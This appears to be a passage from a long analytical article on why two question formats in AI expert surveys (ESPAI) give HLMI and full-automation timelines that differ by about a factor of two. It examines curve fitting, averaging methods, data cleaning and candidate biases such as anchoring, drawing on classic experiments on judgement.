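For HLMI, hardly any of the gap depends on the analysis. The typical answers to the two questions differ by a factor of two before anyone fits a curve, and the published dates differ by the same factor. The analysis matters much more for FAOL. The fixed-years question stops at 50 years, when most respondents still think FAOL is unlikely, so a 50% date for people asked that question has to come from a fitted curve.

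The ESPAI team produces a headline date by cleaning the data, fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. Respondents never see the curves. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in 2024, tested the curve fitting and the averaging, and also tabulated the answers as people gave them.

### The answers before any curve

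These are the 2023 answers on HLMI. The "early" row is for someone who expects HLMI sooner than about 85% of their group, and the "late" row is for someone who expects it later than about 85% of their group.

| Position in the group | Fixed-probabilities question: years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed-years question: chance within 10, 20, 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2, 7, 15 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Median | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |
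| Late | 20, 50, 100 | 0%, 4%, 10% |

The median 50% date on the fixed-probabilities question is 20 years away. On the fixed-years question, the median chance is only 30% at 20 years and reaches 50% at 40 years. The 10% dates also differ, at 5 and 10 years respectively.

The rule that links the two questions implies that at least half the group gives a probability of $p$ or more by year $t$ exactly when at least half the group's dates for $p$ are $t$ or sooner. The median probabilities and the median dates therefore trace one curve, so a median percentage can be compared with a median number of years. Adamczewski noticed that the curves match and suspected a theorem, but had not looked for a proof. The argument here proves it, apart from a technicality in even-sized groups, where the median averages the two middle answers.

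The same argument works at any rank, so the other two rows can also be compared. At the late end, the 10% date is 20 years away on one question and 40 on the other. At the early end, the 50% dates are 7 and 10 years away, a smaller ratio. The gap appears among both sceptics and optimists, so it doesn't come only from a few people with extreme views.

A few enormous answers distort the averages on the fixed-probabilities question. The average answer for the 50% date is 1,310 years, while the median is 20 years. For the 90% date, the average is about 457,000 years. Compared with the fixed-years answers, which average 54.6% at 40 years, these averages make the fixed-probabilities question seem to give much later forecasts. The fixed-years averages don't have this problem because percentages can't go above 100.

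### Fitting a curve to each person

The *gamma fit* gives each respondent a curve from a family with two parameters, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\, dx.$$

If $k$ is above 1, the yearly chance of arrival starts low and rises. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis. For each person, the team chooses the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise the squared differences between the stated probabilities $p_i$ and the curve's probabilities at the matching times $t_i$:

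$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \left(p_i - F(t_i)\right)^2.$$

A curve with two parameters can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three. For the median answers to either type of question, this moves the 50% date by about a year or less. The median fixed-probabilities answers put 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 17 reaches those probabilities at 5, 20 and 53 years. The median fixed-years answers (10%, 30% and 50%) are harder to match. A gamma curve with shape 1.33 and scale 38, which is close to the best fit, gives 12%, 27% and 51%, and reaches 50% after about 39 years instead of 40.

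The curve fits some people's answers much worse. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases it goes almost exactly through two of a person's points and ignores the third. One respondent gave HLMI or another milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared-error formula treats this as a miss of ten percentage points, no worse than turning 50% into 60%. But the curve reduces the chance that the milestone takes longer than 150 years from one in ten to about one in 7,000.

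He argues that the fit should use log loss instead:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3} \left[p_i \log F(t_i) + (1-p_i)\log\left(1-F(t_i)\right)\right].$$

This penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. A fit that turns an answer of 90% into 99.98% is penalised about 27 times as heavily as one that turns 50% into 60%, after subtracting the loss that even a perfect fit would incur.

The change hardly affects the pooled forecast, though it improves many individual curves. Adamczewski estimates that squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. Other standard two- and three-parameter families also made little difference. He also tried "flexible" curves of his own design, which always pass through all three points. These are his commercial product, so he had some reason to hope they would matter, but he rates their effect on the pooled result as minimal.

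He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, beyond noting that most gamma fits were acceptable. In the fixed-probabilities answers he plotted, the point the fit missed badly was always the 10% or the 90% one, never the 50% one, which may help explain why the effect on the 50% date is small.

### Averaging the curves

Adamczewski reports these effects for the two groups together, so a different curve could in principle move one group's date earlier and the other's later without changing the pooled date. The answers limit how large these opposing shifts could be.

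For the fixed-years group, the published 34 years can be checked almost without curves. The team averages everyone's probability for each year, and the average answers were 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% at

$$20 + 20 \times \frac{50 - 34.7}{54.6 - 34.7} \approx 35.4 \text{ years}.$$

The average curve probably rises faster at first and then flattens, which would make the 50% date slightly earlier. Interpolating on a logarithmic time scale, which has that shape, gives 34.1 years. Any reasonable curve must give a similar date, because the 50% date lies between two years that the question asked about.

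The 17-year figure for the fixed-probabilities group can't be checked as simply, because those respondents gave years and the average of those years is useless. To average their probabilities for year 17, the analyst has to fill in each person's curve between the dates they gave. Their answers limit how the analyst can do this. Someone whose 10% date is more than 17 years away must have a probability below 10% at year 17, and someone whose 90% date is sooner than that must have one above 90%.

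The alternative is to take the median probability in each year instead of the mean. If the curves pass exactly through the answers, the result must match the median answers, whatever shape the curves have between those points.

| Method | 50% date, fixed-years question | 50% date, fixed-probabilities question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the gamma curves (published) | 34 years | 17 years | 2.0 |
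| Mean answers joined by a straight line | 35 years | not usable | none |
| Median answers | 40 years | 20 years | 2.0 |

Switching from means to medians moves the fixed-years date six years later and the fixed-probabilities date three years later, so the gap widens from 17 years to 20. The ratio stays at two. The exact match is partly luck, since many people answer in round numbers and the medians are 20 years and 50%.

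Mean and median pooling differ more at the extremes. For every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve is steeper than the mean curve, starting below it and later rising above it. A minority who think HLMI is close pull the mean up in the early years, and a minority who doubt it will come soon hold the mean down later. He prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether it is taken over years or probabilities, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

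The median answers were 20 years (2043) on one question and 40 years (2063) on the other. The published method uses means, so 2047 is not the median respondent's answer, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes it as a median estimate.

Some forecasting researchers recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence. Adamczewski illustrates this with a pair of forecasts, 1% and 10%. If the first drops to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

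He could not apply it to ESPAI because a single 0% forces the whole result to 0%, and many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in any given year. Some respondents also wrote 0% or 100% themselves, which only the fixed-years question allows. At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave HLMI no chance within 10 years. A method that takes extreme probabilities at face value would therefore weigh the two groups' answers differently, and could well widen the gap.

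The published chart also has a shaded 95% confidence band around the average curve, which shows only how much the average would vary with a different sample of respondents. Grace and colleagues note that the band became narrower in 2023 because more people answered. A larger sample does not close the gap between the questions, so the band can be far narrower than the 17 years separating the two groups.

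### Where the curve supplies the date

For FAOL, the 2023 answers leave much more for the analyst to fill in.

| Position in the group | Fixed-probabilities question: years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed-years question: chance within 10, 20, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10, 20, 35 | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| Median | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% |
| Late | 100, 200, 500 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The median fixed-probabilities answer puts the 50% date 70 years away. Among fixed-years answers, the median probability at 50 years is only 10%, and the average is 25%. Any 50% date for the fixed-years group therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about later years.

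Suppose a respondent gave the median answers, 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 94 passes through both points and reaches 50% after about 158 years. Two other common curves, the Weibull and the lognormal, can fit the answers equally well, but they reach 50% after about 142 and 229 years respectively.

Those three do not cover the whole range. The typical person on the fixed-probabilities question put a 10% chance at 40 years and a 50% chance at 70, which is 1.75 times as long. If the same ratio held for the fixed-years group, its 10% date of 50 years would imply a 50% date of about 88 years. The framing gap for FAOL at 50% could then be 18 years, or more than 150, depending on the analysis.

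Some respondents' answers barely constrain the fitted curve. The late row shows that at least 15% of the fixed-years group wrote 0% for 50 years from now, and since their answers can't fall over time, they must have written 0% for the earlier dates too. Any curve that stays near zero for 50 years fits those three zeros closely. It could reach 50% after 100 years or after 10,000, and the choice of curve affects the pooled forecast.

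The published 50% date for FAOL, 2116, is 93 years after the survey, so it falls in this unconstrained region. If the fixed-years group is the later of the two here as well, its date must be later than 2116. When Adamczewski reran the published method with new code, he got 2047 for HLMI, as in the paper, but 2110 for FAOL. He doesn't explain the six-year difference, though small changes in how the code fits poorly determined curves could produce one. The 80% date, 2843, is more than 800 years away and even further from anything the respondents wrote.

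The latest edition has the same problem, since the FAOL date that Portfolio reports is still about 74 years after the survey.

The choice of pooling method also matters more for FAOL. In Adamczewski's plots of the fitted curves, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, and the mean falls between the clusters, where few people's curves are. Both years come after 2073, the last date the fixed-years group saw, so all of that group's probabilities for them are extrapolated. It is unclear how much of the apparent disagreement comes from the respondents and how much from the fitted curves.

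There is still a gap in the raw answers. At the early end, both groups give FAOL a 10% chance within 10 years. But the fixed-probabilities group reaches 50% at 20 years, when the fixed-years group is at 30%, and it reaches 90% at 35 years, while the fixed-years group is only at 60% after 50 years. At the median, the answers can be compared only at 10%, which the fixed-probabilities group reaches at 40 years and the fixed-years group at 50. These comparisons show that the fixed-years question gives later forecasts, but they don't show how much later at the 50% mark.

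Adamczewski's headline forecast gives HLMI and FAOL equal weight and puts the 50% date at 2073, 26 years later than the published HLMI date. Most of the difference comes from adding the FAOL answers rather than from his curves or median pooling. He reports that his method and the published one give very similar 50% dates for each milestone separately.

### Cleaning rules that affect only one question

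Before fitting any curves, Grace and colleagues correct or remove answers that look like mistakes. Several of their rules apply to only one form of the question.

Some people typed "never" or "infinity", all of them on the fixed-probabilities question, and Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years. They say their results did not depend on the exact number. Few people seem to have written "never" about HLMI, judging by the average answers. Four entries of 100 million among 875 people would give an average of 457,000 years, which matches the reported average for the 90% date. The average for the 50% date is far too small to include even one such entry.

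Fitting a gamma curve discards most of what people meant by "never", because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. For someone who gave 10% in 20 years, 50% in 50 years and "never" for 90%, the best-fitting curve reaches 90% after about 100 years. The fit also loses this information for the fixed-years group. Someone who gives HLMI a 60% chance within 40 years may believe the chance will never rise much further, but the fitted curve still rises towards 100%. For HLMI, this affects only the dates for high probabilities.

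Some people answering the fixed-probabilities question typed "2033" when they meant 10 years, so the team subtracted 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000. Without this rule, those people's dates would have been about two thousand years too late, and the framing gap would have looked smaller than it is. The rule would also turn an answer that really meant 2,500 years into 477 years, but that makes no difference to a 50% date a few decades away.

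The team removed answers in which the probability of arrival fell at later dates. This rule applied to both questions and removed answers from 196 people. For those people, the team also removed any fixed-years answers that added up to 100%, since such a total suggests that the respondent divided 100% among the three dates instead of giving the chance of arrival by each one.

That misreading could create a framing gap by itself. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first 10 years, 30% in the next 10 and 50% in the 20 after that should answer 20%, 50% and 100%. If they write 20%, 30% and 50%, their forecast looks much later than it is. Those numbers also rise over time, so the first check would not catch them, and the second check applied only to people who had given a falling answer elsewhere.

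The mistake seems to be rare, however. Only 7 of the 196 people most likely to have misunderstood the question gave any answers that added up to 100%. If the mistake were common enough to explain a twofold gap, far more of them should have done so.

Cleaning also does not seem to have unbalanced the two groups by removing many more people from one than from the other. The averages that reveal the four "never" answers imply that about 875 people answered the fixed-probabilities question, which leaves about 840 of the 1,714 for the fixed-years question.

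The fixed-years questions on HLMI mistakenly stopped at 40 years. This has little effect on the HLMI gap, because the average answer had already passed 50% by then. But the last fixed-years answer is for 2063 on HLMI and 2073 on FAOL, so an analyst needs fitted curves to compare or combine the two milestones at either date, even when using only the fixed-years group.

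## Do anchoring and other known biases explain the gap?

No single known bias explains the whole gap. The best-known candidate is *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to a starting value. It fits respondents' answers about distant dates, but it usually predicts the opposite of their answers about nearer dates. Each of the other candidates fits some milestones but not others. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, the page that gives the effect its name, offers no cause for it and adds, "We have not seen this bias elsewhere."

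### The 1974 experiment

Psychologists had compared the same two ways of asking decades earlier, on questions unrelated to AI. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) introduce anchoring with an experiment that used a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

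Tversky and Kahneman then consider two ways to find out what probabilities a person gives to the values of an unknown quantity, such as a stock index on a particular day. An interviewer can name a percentile and ask for the matching value, as the fixed-probabilities question does, or name a value and ask for the odds that the true figure is higher or lower, as the fixed-years question does. The two procedures should give identical results, but they expected people to start from different places in each.

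Someone asked to name a 90th percentile will probably start from a best estimate and move upwards. If they stop too soon, their range will be too narrow. Someone asked for the odds on a stated value may start from even odds, or may treat the stated value as a reasonable estimate. Either way, if they adjust too little, their odds will be too close to even and their distribution too flat.

Tversky and Kahneman compared the procedures using 24 quantities, including the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group estimated either the 10th or the 90th percentile for each quantity. Another group received the first group's median estimates and stated the odds that each one exceeded the true value. Without bias, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median odds were 3 to 1, equivalent to saying 75% instead of 90%, or 25% instead of 10%.

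Tversky and Kahneman also checked each group's *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that the percentile group put at 10% happened 24% of the time, so that group was overconfident. Events that the odds group put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time, so that group was too cautious.

How cautious the odds group looks depends on whether we use the median or the mean. The median odds of 3 to 1 amount to 25%, almost exactly the rate at which the events happened. Some people must have given odds much closer to even, which pulled the mean up to 34%. The study also used only 24 quantities, and the article doesn't give the size of either group. Still, the difference between 3 to 1 and the expected 9 to 1 is large, and Tversky and Kahneman write that experienced researchers fall into the same biases when they think intuitively.

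### Even odds as the starting point

The 1974 result differs from the gap in the AI surveys because anchoring on even odds flattens a forecast without moving its 50% date. Anchoring raises probabilities that should be below 50% and lowers those that should be above 50%. In 2023, the time until the 50% date for HLMI differed by a factor of two between the fixed-year and fixed-probability forms.

The median answers from 2023 allow a closer test. The comparison is an inference from the published medians, not a result that the ESPAI team reports. The fixed-probabilities medians in the table that AI Impacts published put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20. A straight line between those points gives, for 10 years,

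$$10\% + 40\% \times \frac{10-5}{20-5} \approx 23\%.$$

The same method gives 77% for 40 years. We can predict the effect of anchoring on these figures by assuming that it works as strongly as it did in 1974, when odds of 9 to 1 became 3 to 1. Since 3 is the square root of 9, we take the square root of the odds at each date.

| Years ahead | Implied by the fixed-probabilities medians | Predicted if people anchor on even odds | Median fixed-years answer |
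|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 36% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 77% | 64% | 50% |

Only the 40-year answer moved in the predicted direction, and it moved further than the 1974 experiment would suggest. The 20-year answer should have stayed at 50% but fell to 30%, and the 10-year answer should have risen towards 50% but fell to 10%.

The failure at 10 years doesn't depend on drawing a straight line. The median person in the fixed-probabilities group reached 10% at 5 years, so any curve through their answers must be at 10% or more by year 10. The fixed-years median is the lowest value consistent with those answers.

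The pattern is clearer in odds. The fixed-years group's odds are lower than the implied odds by a factor of 2.7 at 10 years, 2.3 at 20 years and 3.3 at 40 years. Anchoring on even odds would have raised the odds at 10 years, left them unchanged at 20 and lowered them at 40.

The 2016 survey allows a test without interpolation. AI Impacts published the medians for 39 milestones (32 tasks, four occupations, the occupation that each respondent expected to be among the last, FAOL and HLMI). For many of them, the fixed-probabilities group's median date matched a date in the fixed-years question. For instance, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 10% chance of AI writing a bestselling novel was 10 years away, while the fixed-years group's median probability for 10 years was 1%. There are 45 such pairs.

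| Fixed-probabilities group's figure | Number of pairs | Predicted if people anchor on even odds | Fixed-years medians for the same dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | above 10% | 5 lower, 1 higher; middle value about 4% |
| 50% | 20 | 50% | 10 lower, 7 the same, 3 higher; middle value 45% |
| 90% | 19 | between 50% and 90% | 14 in the predicted range, 3 below it, 2 above 90%; middle value 60% |

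Anchoring on even odds predicts the answers well where the fixed-probabilities group said 90%. The results are mixed at 50%, where seven answers stayed the same and most of the others fell. At 10%, the prediction fails for five of the six pairs, but this result is the least secure because there are so few pairs and three of them come from the same sequence of questions about occupations. HLMI is a clear counterexample at the 50% level, since the fixed-years group gave it only 30%.

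Even at the high end, a few answers fell below the supposed starting point of 50%. The fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% chance that within 10 years AI would match human operators at phone banking, and that it would beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The fixed-years group gave each a 40% chance. Starting at 50% and moving too little towards 90% would produce an answer between 50% and 90%.

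Anchoring on even odds fits the survey about AI with subjective experience much better. There, the fixed-years answers were higher for the near term and lower for 2100, the same flattening that the 1974 experiment found. So the bias may well affect forecasts about AI, but it can't explain the gap between the two HLMI dates.

Tversky and Kahneman's other claim, that people who name percentiles give too narrow a range, doesn't explain the HLMI gap either. If it did, the fixed-probabilities curve would be the steeper of the two. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities medians reached 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years, while the fixed-years medians reached them at 10 and 40 years. Both curves took four times as long to reach 50% as to reach 10%, so between those levels they have the same shape, with the fixed-years curve stretched over twice the time. The 2016 curves for HLMI and the occupations are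 less alike, and AI Impacts describes the fixed-years ones as "consistently a little flatter".

### Zero as the starting point

Respondents might not start from even odds. Someone asked the fixed-years question might start from the present, when the chance that HLMI exists is 0%, and raise the figure as they think about 10, 20 and 40 years of progress. If they raise it too little, their probabilities will be too low at every date. Someone asked the fixed-probabilities question might also start from the present and move forward in time. If they move too little, their dates will be too early.

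This version of anchoring predicts the right direction for both question forms. In the 45 direct comparisons from 2016, the fixed-years figure was lower in 32, the same in 7 and higher in 6. This explanation also fits the 2023 HLMI answers at all three dates. It fits the subjective-experience survey badly, because the near-term fixed-years answers in that survey were higher than the fixed-probabilities answers implied.

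Anchoring's good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because an analyst who knows the results can pick the starting point that produces them. Tversky and Kahneman allow the starting point to come from the wording of the problem or from the person's own partial calculation, and the surveys don't record where anyone started. Anchoring on even odds would flatten the curve, and anchoring on zero would shift it later. Without independent evidence of where people start, saying that they anchor on zero is close to restating the gap.

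Anchoring also makes a prediction that no one could get from the existing data alone. If people start from a low number and adjust too little, the effect should reverse when the question asks about the opposite event. A respondent asked for the chance that HLMI will *still not exist* in 40 years would again start from a low number and give too low an answer, which would make HLMI look closer.

### Taking arrival for granted

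In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, respondents given the fixed-years question can answer 0% for every date. The fixed-probabilities question asks "How many years until you expect" each probability. Respondents can type "never", but the wording suggests that a date exists.

Few people resisted that suggestion. In the 2023 answers about FAOL, the average numbers of years for 10%, 50% and 90% were about 508,000, 784,000 and 1,010,000. The ESPAI team had replaced "never" with 100 million years, so these averages roughly match two, three and four people answering "never", out of about 390. So only around 1% of the group said that FAOL would never become 90% likely. For HLMI, at least 85% of the group gave a date within 100 years for a 90% chance, so they left at most a 10% chance that it never arrives.

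Experts in an earlier survey were also willing to name a date. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median expert gave 2075 as the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 90% chance of arriving. AI Impacts adapted the question for its own surveys.

People seem to give "never" more weight when a survey asks about it separately, as researchers and the public both did in the subjective-experience survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks about "whether" and "when" separately. Its panel gave a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and a median year of 2050 if this happens. Someone who held both views would give only a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%.

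Suppose that the fixed-probabilities group answers in the conditional way, as if arrival were certain. Let $c$ be the chance that the milestone ever arrives and $G(t)$ the chance that it arrives within $t$ years if it arrives at all. Then the fixed-probabilities group reports dates from $G$, while the fixed-years group reports

$$F(t) = c \times G(t).$$

Dividing the 2023 fixed-years medians by the implied figures gives values for $c$ of 0.43, 0.60 and 0.65 at 10, 20 and 40 years. The same division for 2016 gives about 0.56 at 20 years and exactly 0.60 at 40. Apart from the 10-year value, these are fairly stable, as this explanation requires, but they are so low that the typical researcher would have to think there is a 35% to 57% chance that HLMI never arrives. If $c$ were instead 80%, the figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the explanation would account for between a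 third and three-fifths of the gap, depending on the date. This estimate is rough because the panel's question used a different definition and a limit of 2100.

Doubt about whether AI will ever do a task can't be the general cause of the gap, because the gap also appears for narrow tasks that both groups thought AI was nearly certain to do within a few decades. For 12 of the 32 tasks in 2016, the fixed-years group gave a median chance of 99% or more within 50 years. For seven of those 12, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 90% chance within 10 years, while the fixed-years group's median answers for 10 years were 40%, 50%, 50%, 55%, 70%, 70% and 90%. One of the seven was answering easy factual questions, which the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance within 10 years.

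Taking arrival for granted may therefore add to the gap for HLMI and FAOL, where "never" is a serious possibility. The 1974 experiment could find a flattening without a shift because every quantity in it, such as the distance between two cities, had a true value, so nobody had to consider whether one existed.

### Underreacting to the length of the period

Another possibility is that people's probabilities rise too slowly as the period gets longer. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who ran large forecasting tournaments on world events, found that many forecasters gave an event nearly the same probability of happening within three months as within six.

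Tversky and Kahneman describe a possible mechanism. They cite an experiment in which Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets. One was on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, putting the marble back each time, which has a 52% chance. Most people preferred to bet on a single draw with a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the 10% chance of one draw and raising it too little for the seven tries.

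HLMI arriving within 40 years is the same kind of event, since it happens if HLMI arrives in any one of those years. With a steady 2% chance each year, the chance over 40 years is $1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 55\%$. Someone who starts from the yearly figure and adjusts too little will give a lower answer. The fixed-probabilities question doesn't ask respondents to combine yearly chances.

If this were the cause, the answers for short periods should match across the two forms, and the shortfall should grow with the length of the period. Instead, the shortfall is about half at every date when measured by the yearly chance of arrival added up over the whole period. This is $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of arrival by the end of the period. On that measure, the fixed-years medians are 40%, 51% and 48% of the implied figures at 10, 20 and 40 years. In percentage points the shortfall does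 grow, from 13 to 20 to 27, but percentage points are a poor measure here because a probability has more room to differ in the middle of the scale than near the ends.

The answers also rise faster with the length of the period than a constant yearly chance would imply. A constant chance that gives 10% within 10 years gives 19% within 20 and 34% within 40, but the median answers for those two longer periods were 30% and 50%. One reason may be that each ESPAI respondent sees all three periods together, which makes their lengths hard to ignore. People might underreact to the length much more if each saw only one period.

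### The years as a hint

Respondents may also take the years in a question as a hint about the answer. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz found that people treat the range of answers on a scale as a sign of what is usual, such as by reporting that they watch more television when the options cover longer times. An AI researcher who sees 10, 20 and 50 years might similarly conclude that the survey's designers expect the milestone within that range.

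If anchoring explains the gap, the fixed-years question should pull forecasts for every milestone towards the years it offers, making tasks that people expect very soon look later and milestones that people expect very late look earlier. The tasks expected soon do look later. For example, the fixed-probabilities group gave AI a 90% chance of winning the World Series of Poker within 5.5 years, while the fixed-years group gave it a 70% chance within 10 years.

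The answers for late milestones contradict the anchoring explanation. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) well beyond 50 years. If the fixed-years question had hinted that FAOL belongs within 50 years, that group should have given higher probabilities. Instead, it gave FAOL a 3% chance within 50 years, compared with 10% from the fixed-probabilities group. The answers about automating AI research show the same pattern.

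AI Impacts used almost the same three periods for everything from poker to the automation of all jobs, so we can't tell from its surveys how different periods would change the answers. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues came closest to a comparison, with a longest period of 50 years for new respondents and 40 for recontacted ones. But the two groups also read different definitions of HLMI, and the periods were not randomly assigned.

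### Inverted questions and round numbers

Turning a question around can change the answer even when no probabilities are involved. Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011) asked either how long a given amount of work would take or how much people could do in a given time. In the example from their title, a person says that reading two pages will take 5 minutes, but expects to read four pages when given 5 minutes.

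The fixed-years question resembles the version that gives people a fixed time, since it names the years and asks how far AI will have progressed. If the analogy held, the fixed-years question would produce earlier forecasts, but for HLMI it produces later ones. The analogy is loose, because the survey asks for a probability rather than an amount of work, and researchers are forecasting a whole field rather than planning their own time. Still, the study shows that people don't automatically work out one answer from the other, which every explanation here has to assume.

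Round numbers affect the answers. All six medians for HLMI in 2023 are round. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities group's 50% date was exactly 10 years away for 15 of the 32 tasks. The fixed-years group's median chance within 10 years was exactly 50% for nine tasks, although the other group's 50% dates for those tasks ranged from 4.5 to 10 years. Many people may have written 50% to mean they had no idea, which would produce the same answers as anchoring on 50%.

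But rounding has no obvious direction. Suppose people round a date to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 years away, whichever is nearest by ratio. The widest step, from 20 to 50, is a factor of 2.5, so rounding can move a date by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.6$. It will move some people's dates earlier and others' later. To double the 50% date for a whole group, nearly everyone would have to round the same way.

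Rounding consistently biases answers only near 0%, because people with a chance of 1% or 2% in mind may write 0%. This could lower the answers for near dates by a percentage point or two, far less than the 20 points that separate the two groups at 20 years.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Random assignment shows that the form of the question causes the gap, but not which part of the form does. The forms differ in whether they give a year or a probability, in the unit of the answer, in the numbers shown, and in whether they suggest that the milestone will arrive. An experiment that changed one of these at a time would better show which ones matter.

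The simplest step would be to repeat the 1974 design. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities medians for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. Researchers could give exactly those periods to a new group and ask for probabilities. If the two forms were equivalent, the answers would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The explanations predict different departures:

| Explanation | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
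|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on even odds, as strong as in 1974 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Anchoring on zero | below 10% | below 50% | below 90% |
| Taking arrival for granted, with a 20% chance of "never" | 8% | 40% | 72% |
| Underreacting to the length of the period | about 10% | below 50% | furthest below its target |
| Round numbers | no consistent direction | no consistent direction | no consistent direction |

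This design would not distinguish anchoring on zero from taking arrival for granted, since both lower every answer. To tell them apart, a survey could ask half of the fixed-years group for the chance that HLMI will exist by each date, and the other half for the chance that it will still not exist. If people anchor on zero, the two halves' probabilities for each date will add up to less than 100%. If the gap comes from people on the fixed-probabilities form taking arrival for granted, the probabilities will add up to about 100%.

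A direct test of whether respondents take HLMI's arrival for granted would be to ask them, before the fixed-probabilities question, how likely it is that HLMI will ever exist. Respondents who have just answered 70% should find it harder to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely, and the gap should shrink.

Researchers could test whether the years act as a hint by asking some people about 10, 20 and 40 years and others about 20, 50 and 100, then comparing the two groups' answers for 20 years. None of the other explanations clearly predicts a difference between those answers. To test whether people underreact to the length of a period, researchers could ask each person about only one period and see whether the answers for 10 and 40 years are closer together than in current surveys.

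No published survey of AI timelines appears to have run any of these experiments, though the 2023 sample was large enough. About 840 people answered the fixed-years question on HLMI that year, enough for four groups of 210. The middle 70% of their probabilities for HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 35 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups' averages would then be about 3.5 points, so a 10-point effect would be distinguishable from chance.

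## Which form of question is more accurate in experiments on judgement?

In experiments with known answers, people are usually more accurate when they give a probability for a stated value, as in the fixed-years question, than when they name a value for a stated probability, as in the fixed-probabilities question. Most of the advantage is in how wide a range people allow for. The experiments offer much less evidence about which form puts the middle of a forecast in the right place, which is where the two HLMI dates from 2023 (2040 and 2057) differ.

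### Students guessing percentages

Several early comparisons come from the psychologist Ward Edwards and his group at the University of Southern California. Fujii, Seaver and Edwards (1977), in *New and Old Biases in Subjective Probability Distributions*, gave 66 undergraduates 20 questions about percentages, such as the share of Californians living in Los Angeles County in 1970, and later dropped two for ambiguous wording.

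Some students named five percentages for each question. They thought the true figure had a 1 in 100 chance of being below the lowest and a 1 in 100 chance of being above the highest. Other students saw five percentages, one of which was the true figure, and gave the odds that the truth was higher or lower than each. Half of each student's questions asked about the opposite share, such as the share of people living outside the county, so that the researchers could check whether estimates of a share and its opposite added up to 100.

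| Measure | Perfect answers | Students who named percentages | Students who gave odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth fell in the outermost 2% of the student's distribution | 2% | 33% | 4% to 6% |
| Truth fell in the middle half of the distribution | 50% | 35% | 26% to 32% |
| Average shortfall from 100 when a share and its opposite are added | 0 | 8.0 points | 4.3 points |

The first row shows the largest difference. Students who named percentages were 98% sure of ranges that missed the truth a third of the time. But Fujii and colleagues point out that a reluctance to give extreme answers could produce both results. A student who avoids very low or very high percentages gives a range that is too narrow, so the truth often falls outside it. A student who avoids odds as long as 99 to 1 will rarely record a miss, because a miss only counts if the student gave odds that long. Someone who answered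 "even odds" to every question would have no misses, but the answers would give the researchers no information. The first row therefore exaggerates how much better the odds were.

In the second row, the students who gave odds did slightly worse. Fujii and colleagues suspect that these students seldom used odds between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1, such as 3 to 2, which left too few answers in the middle of their distributions.

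An earlier experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, reported in 1975 and published in a journal in 1978, also found far fewer misses among people who gave odds. As Fujii and colleagues describe it, the truth fell in the middle half of people's distributions about 50% of the time for both forms, as it should. When people gave probabilities instead of odds, it fell there too often, so their distributions were too wide. ESPAI also asks for probabilities, so the distributions from its fixed-years answers could be too wide too. The odds group in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment was also too cautious.

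The third row is the closest of these results to the framing gap, because it concerns a shift in the whole estimate. On one question, the median estimates were 51% for a share and 32% for the remainder, which add up to 83% instead of 100%. Among students who named percentages, 14 of the 18 questions showed an underestimate of this kind and none showed an overestimate. Among students who gave odds, 5 questions showed an underestimate, 3 an overestimate and 10 neither. Naming percentages seems to have lowered the estimates. If the same thing happens with years, people who are asked to name a date will choose one that is too early, and the fixed-probability question does give the earlier dates.

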